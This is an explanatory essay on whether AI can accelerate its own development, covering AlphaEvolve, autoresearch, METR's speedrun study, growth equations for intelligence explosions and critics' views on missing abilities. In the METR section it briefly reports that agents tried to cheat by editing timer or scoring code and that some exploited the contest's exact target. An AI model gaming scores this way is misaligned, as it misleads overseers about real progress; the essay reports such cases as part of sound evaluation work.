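Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system that improves other programs, some of which help to train the models it runs on. The user supplies a problem description, an initial program and code that scores solutions. Two Gemini models then propose changes, a fast one to generate many ideas and a stronger one to generate better ideas. AlphaEvolve runs, scores and stores each new program, then includes the promising ones as examples in later prompts.

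One of AlphaEvolve's programs decides which machine in Google's data centres should take each job. Google first tested it in a simulator built from past workloads, then put it to use and measured an average saving of 0.7 per cent of the company's worldwide computing resources. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to split up a large matrix multiplication used in training Gemini, which made the operation 23 per cent faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent. Tuning such an operation took AlphaEvolve days instead of the weeks experts had needed.

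The training result is a form of feedback, since Gemini helped to reduce the cost of training Gemini, but the effect is small. If better algorithms multiply effective compute by three each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, the field gains 1 per cent about every three days. AlphaEvolve would have to keep finding such savings to change that pace, and each operation has only so much waste to remove. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that engineers regularly used the system in designing the company's next AI chips. The system had also found better rules for deciding what to keep in a computer's fast memory in two days, a task that had previously taken people months. The update covered many new uses but reported no further cut in Gemini's training time.

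AlphaEvolve needs a reliable scoring program. In Scientific American's *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science*, Simon Frieder, a mathematician at Oxford, said AlphaEvolve would probably apply only to the "narrow slice" of tasks that people can express as problems for code to solve. Writing the scoring program can be a large part of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that experts spent many months discovering hidden constraints and adjusting the scoring until the system produced valid solutions, so people were still deciding what counted as a better solution.

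### Automated experiments in 2026

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, released autoresearch, in which an agent runs machine-learning experiments. The agent edits the code that trains a small language model, trains the model for about five minutes on one graphics processor (GPU), and keeps the change if the model predicts text better. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, report that over about two days the agent tried around 700 changes and kept around 20, which together made it about 11 per cent faster to train a model to the level of GPT-2. Karpathy had missed all of these changes when he tuned the code himself. He considered the gains real but not ground-breaking research. Many came from adjusting numerical settings, and one kind of change that worked was a different random seed, which suggests that some of the gains were luck.

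Autoresearch changes training code, which is closer to designing a successor than what the DGM did. However, the model it improves is far smaller than the model that runs the agent, so the agent is no better at research afterwards.

Another 2026 system, TTT-Discover, does change its own weights, by continuing to train its model while the model works on a single problem. Cunningham and Shetty report that its GPU code for one operation in AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein structures, ran more than 15 per cent faster than the best human version. The engineers who had set the task thought its strategy resembled that of the best human entries, "but executed better". The extra training is for the current problem and need not make the model better at the next one.

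The clearest comparison between agents and people comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a model of GPT-2's quality as fast as possible on eight GPUs. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors cut the time from 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, used the contest to measure an agent's "expenditure horizon", the budget below which the agent would achieve more improvement than a human and above which it would achieve less.

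METR first had to estimate the cost of human progress. In interviews, two leading contributors estimated that six of their records, which together brought a 9.8 per cent improvement, had taken them about 140 hours. METR combined the interviews with a language model's estimates for the other records and arrived at roughly 16 hours, or about $2,500, for each 1 per cent improvement. The estimate is rough, and it leaves out the time other researchers had spent on ideas the contributors borrowed.

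METR then gave six models up to $10,000 each and up to five days to improve on the 78th record of 85.56 seconds. Agents had tried to cheat in earlier trials, so METR put the timer and the scoring code where the agents could not edit them, much as Lenat had done with EURISKO. It also discarded runs that had started from a much older record, because the models had memorized some of the improvements people had made since then.

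GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but the gains proved to be noise when METR retested their programs. GPT-5.5 achieved a real gain of about 1 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5 per cent. At METR's estimated price, $10,000 of human labour would have bought about 4 per cent. The expenditure horizons were $2,300 for GPT-5.5 and $3,300 for Opus 4.8, the latter equal to about three days of one person's work at $150 an hour. The horizons depend heavily on the estimated price of human progress. Both would fall below $200 if people could gain 1 per cent for $1,000, and both would exceed $9,000 if the same gain cost $10,000.

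The contest's maintainer reviewed the two models' changes and judged about 70 per cent of the ideas good enough to accept, though these accounted for only 50 to 60 per cent of the speed-up. The maintainer most liked GPT-5.5's overhaul of the code that feeds data to the GPUs. Some of the rejected changes exploited the contest's exact target, for example by stopping training as soon as the model reached it. The maintainer described most of the agents' work as "fiddling with knobs" that would be less useful for other models. By contrast, Muon, a training method that human contributors invented for the speedrun in 2024, cut the time by 21 per cent, and developers have since used it in models thousands of times larger.

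The newer agents' progress slowed as they spent more, but each doubling of the budget still brought roughly the same further gain, even when budgets reached thousands of dollars. METR's set-up was also wasteful, with experiments making up 70 to 90 per cent of the cost in most runs. METR expected a more economical set-up to achieve the same gains for less money, but probably not larger gains. The study tested agents working alone, so a person using the same agents might have done better than either alone.

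### Why agents find the easy gains first

If an agent can gain 1 per cent for less than a human would charge, it seems that a company could run it ten times and get ten times the gain. Cunningham and Shetty explain why this fails by comparing possible improvements to apples on a tree. A robot picks quickly but can reach only the lower branches. A human picks more slowly and can reach the whole tree. The share of apples still on the tree is

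λ·e^(−h − a) + (1 − λ)·e^(−h)

where λ is the share within the robot's reach, and h and a are the amounts spent on the human and the robot, each multiplied by how fast that picker finds apples. The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick. The second covers the high ones, which only the human can, so a does not appear in it.

Suppose the tree has 100 apples and the robot can reach 20 of them. For the same money, the robot searches its part of the tree ten times as fast as the human searches the whole tree. With $1,000, the robot picks 13 apples and the human picks 10. At about $1,800, they have picked the same number, and this amount is the robot's expenditure horizon. With $5,000, the robot has picked all 20 of its apples and the human has picked 39. Spending more on the robot, or adding a second identical one, would yield no more apples because both can reach only the same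 20.

In this model, a company should spend on agents first and switch to people once the agents' returns fall to the human level. An agent will also look weaker on a problem that other agents have already worked on. This may have shortened METR's horizons, because at least one of the 78 speedrun records came from an AI. Cunningham and Shetty estimated that, as of March 2026, agents were worth between a week and a month of professional work on well-studied problems. METR's later figure of about three days may be lower partly because of the earlier AI work.

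The model leaves out agents that make people faster and shortages of computing power for experiments, and it treats all apples within a picker's reach as equally easy to find. Human discoveries may also expose new low apples, as when a new training method comes with a dozen settings to tune. Cunningham and Shetty expect real progress to look smoother than it does in the model, partly for this reason and partly because companies release new AI models so often.

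Each new model is a taller robot, and self-improvement occurs when the apples make the next robot taller. This loop sustains itself without human help only if β·f(λ) is greater than 1, where β is the height gained per unit of apples and f(λ) is the density of apples at the robot's current height. The product plays the same role as k in the nuclear pile. It can change with height, so a robot might grow rapidly through thick branches and stall at a bare stretch of trunk.

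AI agents are certainly getting better. On the speedrun, agents using GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, both released in 2025, made no real gain, while those using the models of mid-2026 gained 1 or 1.5 per cent. But people and larger training runs produced much of that improvement, so it does not show how much the agents would have improved through their own work alone.

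## When does a self-improvement loop accelerate, and when does it fade?

Progress in AI may slow even if AI contributes to its own development. The outcome depends on whether each gain in ability shortens or lengthens the wait for the next one. Economists and computer scientists study this with equations that relate an AI's capability to how fast that capability is rising. The simplest equation has only two constants.

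### The growth equation

Let A be an AI's capability and dA/dt the speed at which it rises. The usual equation is

dA/dt = kA^r

The constant k sets the overall pace, and r is the growth exponent. If r is 1, doubling the AI's capability doubles its speed of improvement. If r is below 1, the speed less than doubles, and if r is above 1, it more than doubles.

Dividing both sides by A gives capability's proportional growth rate per year, kA^(r − 1). Each doubling of capability therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^(r − 1), which raises it by 23 per cent if r = 1.3 and lowers it by 19 per cent if r = 0.7. The table compares these two cases with r = 1, starting from A = 1 with k = 1 a year.

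| | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability after 1 year | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| After 2 years | 4.8 | 7.4 | 21 |
| After 3 years | 8.5 | 20 | 2,150 |
| Length of the first four doublings, in months | 9.2, 11.4, 14.0, 17.3 | 8.3 each | 7.5, 6.1, 5.0, 4.0 |

When r is 1.3, each doubling takes about 81 per cent as long as the one before. Because the doubling times shrink by a fixed proportion, they add up to a finite total, here 40 months. Capability is about 219,000 after 39 months and passes every finite level before month 40 ends. Ord uses "singularity" to mean the vertical asymptote, the vertical line on the graph at that date. Any exponent above 1 produces a singularity, though it may be far off.

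When r is 0.7, capability never stops growing, but its percentage growth rate keeps falling. After ten years it reaches about 100, compared with 22,000 under exponential growth (r = 1).

The three cases are hard to tell apart early on, because their capabilities differ by less than 40 per cent after a year. Exponents closer to 1 are even harder to distinguish. After three years, an exponent of 0.95 gives a capability of 16 and one of 1.05 gives 26, but only the second curve has a vertical asymptote, at 20 years. Ord warns that all such feedback loops are extremely sensitive to small differences near the borderline. Measurements of AI capability are rough, so if the true exponent is near 1, it will be very hard to find out whether it is above or below 1.

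### Where the exponent comes from

The growth equation does not explain why r should have one value or another. Many recent papers derive it from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In his model,

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1 − β)

where A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each one is.

The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the staff raises the speed of progress by only 52 per cent. The exponent β, which is above 0, accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.3, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate a fixed staff can achieve by 19 per cent.

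With a fixed number of researchers, the growth exponent is 1 − β, which is always below 1, so progress fades. Jones attributed the steady growth of real economies to a growing population, which supplied more and more researchers.

AI could supply them much faster. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a loop with two parts: better AI enlarges the effective research workforce, and the larger workforce produces better AI. To put this into Jones's model, let A be the efficiency of AI software. A company with a fixed amount of compute, C, can then run twice as many AI researchers whenever A doubles, so L = CA. Replacing L with CA in the equation gives

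dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1 + λ − β)

The growth exponent is now 1 + λ − β, which exceeds 1 only if λ exceeds β, meaning the benefit of a larger workforce outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. If λ is 0.6, a β of 0.3 gives the exponent of 1.3 in the table above, and a β of 0.9 gives 0.7. Cunningham and colleagues note that in industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research effort, so nobody can assume β is small.

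The formula also assumes that AI does all the research. Suppose instead that AI and human labour are interchangeable and AI supplies a share s of the total. A 1 per cent gain in efficiency then enlarges the workforce by only s per cent, and the exponent becomes 1 + sλ − β. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.3, the exponent is 0.8 when AI does a sixth of the work and exceeds 1 when AI does more than half. Progress at the same laboratory could go from fading to accelerating as AI's share grows, with no change in how hard ideas are to find. This is one way to interpret the threshold that earlier writers looked for in a single machine's abilities.

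The letter r can mean different things in this literature. In a 2025 report for Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used it for the return to R&D, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. In Jones's model, growth is steady when added researchers exactly offset ideas becoming harder to find, so that λ times the growth rate of L equals β times the growth rate of A. The return to R&D is therefore λ/β.

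The growth exponent and the return to R&D exceed 1 in exactly the same cases, but they are different quantities. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.3, the exponent is 1.3 and the return is 2. Mistakenly using 2 as the exponent in the growth equation would put the asymptote at 1 year instead of 3.3.

### Adding up the feedback paths

Jones's equation has a particular form that real research may not fit. Cunningham and colleagues derived a more general condition from elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a 1 per cent change in one input. Suppose algorithmic efficiency rises by 1 per cent while staff and compute stay fixed. If the speed of improvement then rises by more than 1 per cent, the growth rate increases and the acceleration sustains itself. If it rises by exactly 1 per cent, growth is exponential, and if it rises by less, progress fades.

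In their baseline model, better algorithms affect the speed of improvement in two ways. The direct effect is that past discoveries make the next ones easier or harder to find. The indirect effect, which they call the core feedback loop, is that better algorithms make the AI more capable, so it finds further improvements faster. Multiplying the elasticities along each path and adding the results gives the total effect, which must be more than 1 for the loop to accelerate.

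Suppose the direct effect is 0.4, a 1 per cent gain in efficiency makes the AI 2 per cent more capable, and each 1 per cent gain in capability speeds up improvement by 0.25 per cent. The core loop contributes 2 × 0.25 = 0.5, so the total is 0.9. This is below 1, so progress fades. If the AI later becomes more useful in research, so that each 1 per cent gain in capability speeds up improvement by 0.35 per cent, the core loop contributes 0.7. The total rises to 1.1, and progress accelerates.

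Jones's model is a special case of this rule. The direct path contributes 1 − β. The path through AI labour contributes λ, because a 1 per cent gain in efficiency adds 1 per cent to the workforce, which adds λ per cent to the speed of progress. The sum is 1 + λ − β, as before.

Capability has no natural unit, but the rule's result also doesn't depend on the scale used to measure it. If a different scale counted the 2 per cent gain in the example as 4 per cent, each 1 per cent on that scale would speed up improvement by half as much, and the core loop would still contribute 0.5.

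Elasticities can change, however, so the condition describes only the present. If research needs human judgement or computing power for experiments as well as AI labour, adding more AI labour will help less and less, and the core loop will weaken. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gives two necessary conditions for an explosion, one of which is that research labour can readily replace compute.

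Slower loops also operate outside the laboratory. More capable AI earns more money, which pays for more chips and data, which make AI more capable again. Cunningham and colleagues include these economic loops in the total, so AI progress might accelerate even if the research loop alone would fade. Compute is then no longer fixed, and the acceleration depends on people continuing to build chips and data centres.

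### More workers or better ones

Counting AI labour in a single number implies that enough copies of a weak AI could do anything a strong one can. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) illustrates how strange this is with the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If research output depends only on the total quantity of labour, then some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford.

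Karthik Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, finds this implausible. His model instead divides research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only humans can do. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much of that work it does per unit of compute. Doing a familiar task better therefore counts as efficiency, unlike in ordinary usage. Both have to improve fast enough, and rapid progress in one can't make up for slow progress in the other.

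Making AI more efficient at the research tasks it can already do raises output only up to a ceiling, which rises only as the share of tasks that need humans shrinks. If AI can do 90 per cent of the tasks and does them instantly, the human researchers can all move to the remaining 10 per cent. But if research needs every task in fixed proportions, output can rise at most tenfold. When AI can do 99 per cent of the tasks, the limit is a hundredfold. These limits are higher if researchers can partly replace one kind of task with another.

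If AI improves only in capability, the loop fades for a different reason. Suppose a company's compute can run the equivalent of 1,000 AI researchers. If AI learns to do more kinds of task, the company can use those 1,000 more widely, but it still has only 1,000. Ideas keep getting harder to find, so progress fades just as it does for a human staff of fixed size.

In Tadepalli's model, an explosion is possible even though AI never takes over every task, as long as the human share shrinks fast enough. His condition is easier to test than earlier ones that assumed full automation, because researchers can observe how quickly AI is taking over tasks today. It also means that two companies with equally efficient AI could have very different prospects if one company's models are learning new kinds of research work while the other's are only getting cheaper at the old kinds.

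### Acceleration that stays narrow

The core loop requires AI to get better only at improving AI. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which produce value in the rest of the economy. Of the two, only narrow capabilities appear in the condition for algorithmic progress to accelerate.

Broad capabilities could benefit too, but the link between better algorithms and broad capabilities may weaken. Suppose the feedback paths add up to 1.2, so algorithmic efficiency is accelerating, but each 1 per cent gain in efficiency reduces the elasticity of broad capabilities to efficiency by 0.3 per cent, perhaps because developers lack training data for most kinds of work. The total for broad capabilities is then 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9, so they keep improving at a slowing rate even as the AI's progress in AI research accelerates.

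Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one, though they admit that this distinction is too clean. They expect a narrow acceleration to include whatever a computer can check easily, such as programming, games and much of mathematics, so it would still matter outside AI companies. It might also spread if an AI that was only trying to raise benchmark scores discovered how to learn from very few examples while in use, which would help with almost any job.

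A similar problem can arise inside AI research, because AI will probably help with some parts of building a model more than others. Suppose training depends on two processes that each use 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only the second. Making that process ten times as efficient reduces the total from 100 units to 55, and making it a thousand times as efficient reduces the total to 50.05. Even an unlimited improvement could only halve the total. AlphaEvolve's speed-up of a single operation made little difference to Gemini's total training time for the same reason.

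The spurt ends as the elasticity falls. At the start, a 1 per cent improvement in the second process makes training overall about 0.5 per cent more efficient. After the tenfold gain, the same improvement adds only 0.09 per cent, because the process now accounts for 5 units out of 55. An accelerating loop can therefore drop below 1 while AI is still making rapid progress on its own part of the work.

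The second process may also have a limit. If the code for an operation already runs at half of a chip's theoretical speed, improvements can at most double its speed. Other algorithms have improved by many orders of magnitude and may still have much room to improve.

Cunningham and colleagues call these episodes growth spurts. A spurt ends when the slowest component of research limits progress, and it can resume if AI starts to help with that component too. They expect the largest early gains in work that is easy to check, such as making models run faster, and smaller gains in designing new architectures, where tests are expensive. A few months of accelerating progress would therefore be weak evidence of a lasting explosion unless the gains extended to the parts of research that are hard to check.

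### Faster than exponential without a singularity

In the equation dA/dt = kA^r, capability (A) either grows no faster than exponentially or reaches infinity in a finite time. Ord shows that this sharp division comes from the form of the equation. If dA/dt = A ln(A), for example, capability grows faster than any exponential but remains finite at all times. Starting from about 2.7, it reaches 15 after one year, 1,600 after two and 530 million after three.

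Doubling times explain how this is possible. When r is 1.3, each doubling takes 81 per cent as long as the last, so even infinitely many doublings take a finite time. With the logarithm, the doubling times eventually follow roughly the pattern 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, which shrinks towards zero so slowly that the sum has no limit. An equation of this kind might apply if AI researchers learned a little from one another, so that each one's contribution rose with the logarithm of their number. Kurzweil preferred the logarithmic equation in 2003 because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

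Ord considers this case little more than a curiosity by itself, but it becomes important once the equations include the time that improvement takes. In a differential equation, every tiny gain immediately helps to produce the next, whereas in reality developers must train, test and deploy a new model before it can contribute. Ord calls the time for one pass around the loop the generation time, a term also used in the study of epidemics and nuclear reactions.

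If r is 2, k is 1 a year and capability starts at 1, capability in the continuous equation goes to infinity after exactly one year. If each generation instead takes a full year and adds the square of current capability, capability goes from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. This is far faster than exponential growth, but capability stays finite because any finite period contains only finitely many generations, each adding a finite amount. No rate of improvement can produce a singularity while the generation time stays above some minimum.

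A singularity therefore needs infinitely many generations in a finite time. Solomonoff's speed explosion, in which AIs design the chips they run on, meets this requirement because each doubling takes half as long as the last:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

Under Ord's theorem, a singularity occurs if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains in capability add up to an infinite one. The two conditions are independent, and far exceeding one does not make up for failing the other.

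Suppose successive generations take 12, 6, 4 and 3 months, so that the nth takes 12/n months. The hundredth is finished after 5.2 years and the millionth after 14.4, but there is no date by which infinitely many are finished, so there would be no singularity even if each generation multiplied capability a millionfold. If each generation instead takes half as long as the one before, starting at 12 months, the times add up to two years, and a singularity follows even if each generation adds only one unit of capability.

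Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but it will soon run out of useful changes if the model stays the same. Designing a better way to train the model takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines might take decades. AI might shorten all of these times considerably, but each probably has some minimum.

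If so, growth that is faster than exponential but has no singularity becomes, in Ord's words, "the default". He expects a typical intelligence explosion to have several phases. Capability first grows exponentially at the pace of human research. As AI takes over the work, the generation time falls and growth speeds up. When the generation time reaches its minimum, growth becomes exponential again at a much faster rate, assuming that each generation still improves capability by the same proportion. Finally, capability levels off near a limit that might come from the hardware, the type of algorithm or the training data, and that could be far below the highest intelligence physically possible.

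This result also holds when progress is continuous rather than a series of separate jumps, as in a large company that has hundreds of overlapping projects and adopts small improvements every day. Ord gets the same result from a continuous equation in which today's speed of progress depends on the AI's capability some fixed time ago. The delay rules out a singularity, and overlapping projects don't remove it.

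Most of the dangers people associate with an intelligence explosion depend on very fast progress and would not require a singularity. If no generation in Solomonoff's model can take less than a month, the doublings stop getting shorter after nearly four years, and growth is then exponential, at about 4,000-fold a year. Ord points out that even a tenfold speed-up, with no change in the shape of the curve, would fit a decade of human-paced progress into each year.

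Ord's result changes which signs are worth looking for. A rising growth rate is not enough to show that capability is approaching a vertical asymptote. Many economists' models would imply one if capability grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after. But if the growth rate simply kept rising by 10 percentage points a month, capability would be about 310 times higher after a year, with no asymptote. Shrinking doubling times are not enough either, because they can come entirely from larger gains per generation. Ord therefore suggests that governments might require AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training.

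### What the equations leave out

The largest omission from the version of Jones's model above is intelligence. The variable A is the efficiency of the software, so the loop produces more AI researchers of the same quality, which Ord calls a labour explosion. He sees this as something like a lower bound, since the AIs could also work on making their successors more intelligent, and presumably would where that helped more. But the equations don't describe how much a more intelligent researcher would add, which was central to Good's argument.

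Putting intelligence into the equation would require a way to measure it, and researchers don't agree on what to measure. Some would average an AI's scores on many kinds of task. Others, such as François Chollet, define intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new abilities, so an AI that needed far more data than a person to reach the same score would count as less intelligent.

People could agree on how to rank AI systems and still disagree about how far apart they are. Chess programs have gained roughly the same number of Elo points each year. But every 400 points multiply a player's odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so the same progress is exponential when measured in odds. Neither scale is wrong, so whether AI capability is accelerating or slowing down can depend on the choice of scale.

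A vertical asymptote is less sensitive to this choice, because if a quantity passes every finite level by some date, so does its logarithm. But some scales can reach infinity without anything remarkable happening. Ord's example is the average time a system works before making a mistake. If it stops making mistakes, that time becomes infinite, even though its success rate has only risen from nearly 100 per cent to 100 per cent. METR's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that an AI completes half the time, has a similar weakness. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in METR's tests, but the system might still be poor at other kinds.

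The simpler models also treat better algorithms and more training compute as interchangeable. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme alternative, in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithmic efficiency and training compute. With 10 units of compute, capability cannot exceed 100 however good the algorithms become, so a software loop would stall until somebody built more computers. But developers may have favoured algorithms that need a lot of compute only because they had plenty of it, and an AI with a fixed supply might look for other kinds. Tadepalli's model doesn't address this question or any shortage of compute for experiments, because it uses compute only to run AI researchers.

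Finally, a short stretch of data is not enough to predict the outcome under any of these equations. Whether there is a singularity depends on the whole course of the loop, and faster progress later can make up for a slow period. Ord would count a measured elasticity above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion and one below 1 as limited evidence against it. He would also want to know how the elasticity has been changing and how far generation times can fall. Self-sustaining acceleration is easier to test for, because it concerns what the loop is doing now. Cunningham and colleagues would consider it notable even if it proved temporary.

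## Which abilities do critics say are still missing?

A self-improvement loop can accelerate only if AI does enough of the research that makes AI better. Many critics think AI can't do enough, because research depends on some ability that it lacks. They have named different abilities at different times, and newer systems have made several of the claims outdated, so the date of a claim matters. The standard for having an ability matters too, and critics have often left it vague.

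### A science of the mind

In "The Singularity Isn't Near", published in Technology Review in October 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves argued that Kurzweil's date of 2045 for the singularity was much too early. According to AI Impacts' summary, *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they argued that human-level AI needs software as well as fast hardware. People could get that software by understanding the brain in scientific detail, duplicating brains, or creating something equivalent from scratch. Understanding the brain by 2045, they argued, would require science to speed up enormously.

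Allen and Greaves expected science to slow down because of what they called the complexity brake. In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they wrote that understanding the brain's structure "is getting harder as we learn more". Each discovery reveals more detail to explain. They didn't think building a mind from scratch would avoid the problem, because the AI programs of the time worked only in narrow areas and often produced nonsense outside them.

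Kurzweil replied in the same magazine later that month. He argued that the brain's design can't be as complicated as Allen and Greaves feared, because the genome that specifies it contains only about 50 million bytes after compression, and about half of that concerns the brain. He attributed the rest of the brain's apparent complexity to repeated patterns and learning. He also pointed to IBM's Watson program, which had beaten the best human players of the quiz show Jeopardy! that year after reading 200 million pages of text. Cannon (2011) argued in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* that people can scan and simulate a system without understanding it.

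Language models have since shown that a deep science of cognition does not have to come first. Developers trained them without a theory of the mind, and researchers can still explain only a small part of how the models' weights work. This was the from-scratch route, which Allen and Greaves had thought unpromising. Kurzweil wasn't entirely right either, since he had expected brain research to guide the work, but his example of a program that gained its knowledge by reading was close to what happened.

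Part of the critics' argument still holds. No human or AI understands a large model well enough to rewrite its weights deliberately, the way Yudkowsky's seed AI was supposed to rewrite itself, so developers improve models by training and experiment. The complexity brake might also apply to AI research if new ideas keep getting harder to find.

### Models of the world and reliable generalisation

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then chief AI scientist at Meta, raised a different objection in a 2022 paper, "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence". He argued that an intelligent agent needs a world model, which predicts the results of the agent's actions. Long before they can read about gravity, infants learn that unsupported objects fall. A world model lets an agent test plans internally and discard the bad ones, so it doesn't have to copy plans it has seen or make serious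 mistakes. LeCun doubts that a system can learn such a model by predicting words. Predicting every pixel of a video wouldn't work well either, because most of the detail is unpredictable. He proposes training networks to predict an abstract summary of what comes next instead.

The psychologist Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks do well on cases similar to their training examples and fail unpredictably on others. In 1998 he trained a small network to copy binary numbers but showed it only even ones, which end in 0. When he gave it odd numbers, it still put a 0 at the end. Marcus repeated the argument about much larger networks in his 2022 essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". This weakness would be serious in a self-improving AI, because a new kind of successor would differ from anything in the training data.

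A fair test of both claims would check whether an AI placed in an unfamiliar environment without instructions could work out the rules and plan with them as well as a person can. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games, does roughly this. R&D World reported that every leading model scored below 1 per cent when the benchmark launched, although people could solve every game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7 per cent when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. With software that also preserved its hidden reasoning between calls, it scored 99.9 per cent and used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels.

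Astra did this by writing down each game's mechanics as logical rules in its own shorthand. This partly supports Marcus, who has long said that AI needs explicit symbols and rules. But he wanted engineers to build them in, and Astra produced them itself.

The result refutes the claim that such models can't form a world model of anything new. It is much weaker evidence about whether they can model the physical world, where objects don't follow a few exact rules. A weakness there may not matter much to the software loop, because an AI researcher works mostly with code, data and training runs, but it would matter more to an AI that had to run a chip factory.

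Reliability is still a problem on longer tasks. *AstaBench update spring 2026* (2026), from Ai2, the research institute Allen founded, found that strong results in coding, reading the literature and analysing data did not automatically carry over to completing a whole scientific project. Models have improved a lot since then, but someone who accepts the ARC-AGI-3 result could still reasonably hold Marcus's view about projects that take weeks.

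### Learning on the job

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in June 2025 that language models don't learn on the job the way people do. New employees often become valuable over months, as they learn from mistakes and discover what their employer wants, but a language model starts every session with the same weights, so whatever it worked out in the last session is lost unless somebody saved it. This was Patel's main reason for expecting AI to take longer to replace office workers than many people in the industry thought. In AI research, an agent with no record of why an experiment failed may run it again.

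A model that fully had this ability would get steadily better at a job by doing it and would keep what it learned, without its developers retraining it. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), at Tencent and Fudan University, describe a more limited ability called context learning, in which a model learns from the material provided with a task and reasons with that new knowledge.

Developers have begun to work around the problem with better records. A model can consider only a limited amount of text at once. Earlier models summarised their work when they reached that limit, and a summary might leave out why a repair had failed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes an experimental feature that lets the model keep notes throughout a long job and search its earlier messages and test results. This improves the model's memory of the job, but doesn't make it more skilled because its weights stay the same.

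That might be enough for a self-improvement loop. A company could use the records of its agents' work to train the next model, so that the series of models would learn on the job even though no single model did. Patel has become much less sceptical. Salvaggio (2026) reports in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Patel predicted in November 2026 that AI as good as the best human AI researchers was "a couple of months away".

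### What AI researchers said was missing

Many AI researchers point to a different gap. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 people, out of 182 invited. Seven worked at leading AI companies and four had done so before. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at non-profits. The organisations included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Stanford, Princeton and Berkeley.

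Seventeen of the 25 expected AI to progress from helping with programming to working more independently and eventually making scientific discoveries. Most researchers at the leading companies saw a fairly clear path to this through gradual improvements, while several academics thought AI would need conceptual breakthroughs. Sixteen people gave technical reasons for doubting that growth would be explosive, and 11 named computing power as a possible limit. Field and colleagues say in one passage that one person ruled out recursive self-improvement, and in another that two did.

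Fifteen people, including optimists and sceptics, distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them thought the difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI can already produce ideas in bulk. A doctoral student argued that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, and that a model trained on all of them tends to learn what is typical.

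The sample was small and not random, and ten of the participants came through recommendations or professional contacts. Incentives may also explain some of the division. Academics said their colleagues might take them for cranks if they discussed an intelligence explosion, and the more sceptical participants said companies have investors to impress. The interviews took place in August and September 2025, before most of the measurements of research taste.

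### Choosing experiments

Research taste is skill at choosing which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. *TastyBench*, an attempt to measure it, distinguishes "strategic taste", which is choosing a problem to work on, from "tactical taste", which is choosing how to approach it. A model would have tactical taste if it could make as much progress on a given problem as an expert with the same computing power for experiments.

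In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested models' taste on eight AI research tasks, including choosing training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. To separate taste from programming skill, they split the work between two agents. The model under test, called the Researcher, described experiments in words and interpreted the results. A second agent, the same in every run, wrote the code, ran the experiments and reported back. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one GPU, within an overall limit of 120 hours.

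Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two to a task, without AI help in designing experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn took the best human attempt at each task as the standard and compared how much GPU time a model and that expert needed to reach the same score. If the expert needed 40 hours and a model needed 20, the model's "compute multiplier" was 2.

The best of the 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, so it needed less than half as much GPU time as the best experts. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human run. The leading models' multiplier had doubled about every 14 months until December 2025, and about every three months since then. The estimate for any single model is uncertain because there were only eight tasks (the range for Opus 5.5 is 1.15 to 4.37). Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in the trend.

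Newer models reach a good solution much sooner, but the quality of their final solutions is not improving any faster than before. That quality, measured by how far a model improved on a weak starting solution relative to the expert, doubled about every 14.6 months throughout the period. Speed is still valuable to a company that is short of GPUs for experiments, but a self-improvement loop that depends on discoveries nobody has made yet would also need the final solutions to improve faster.

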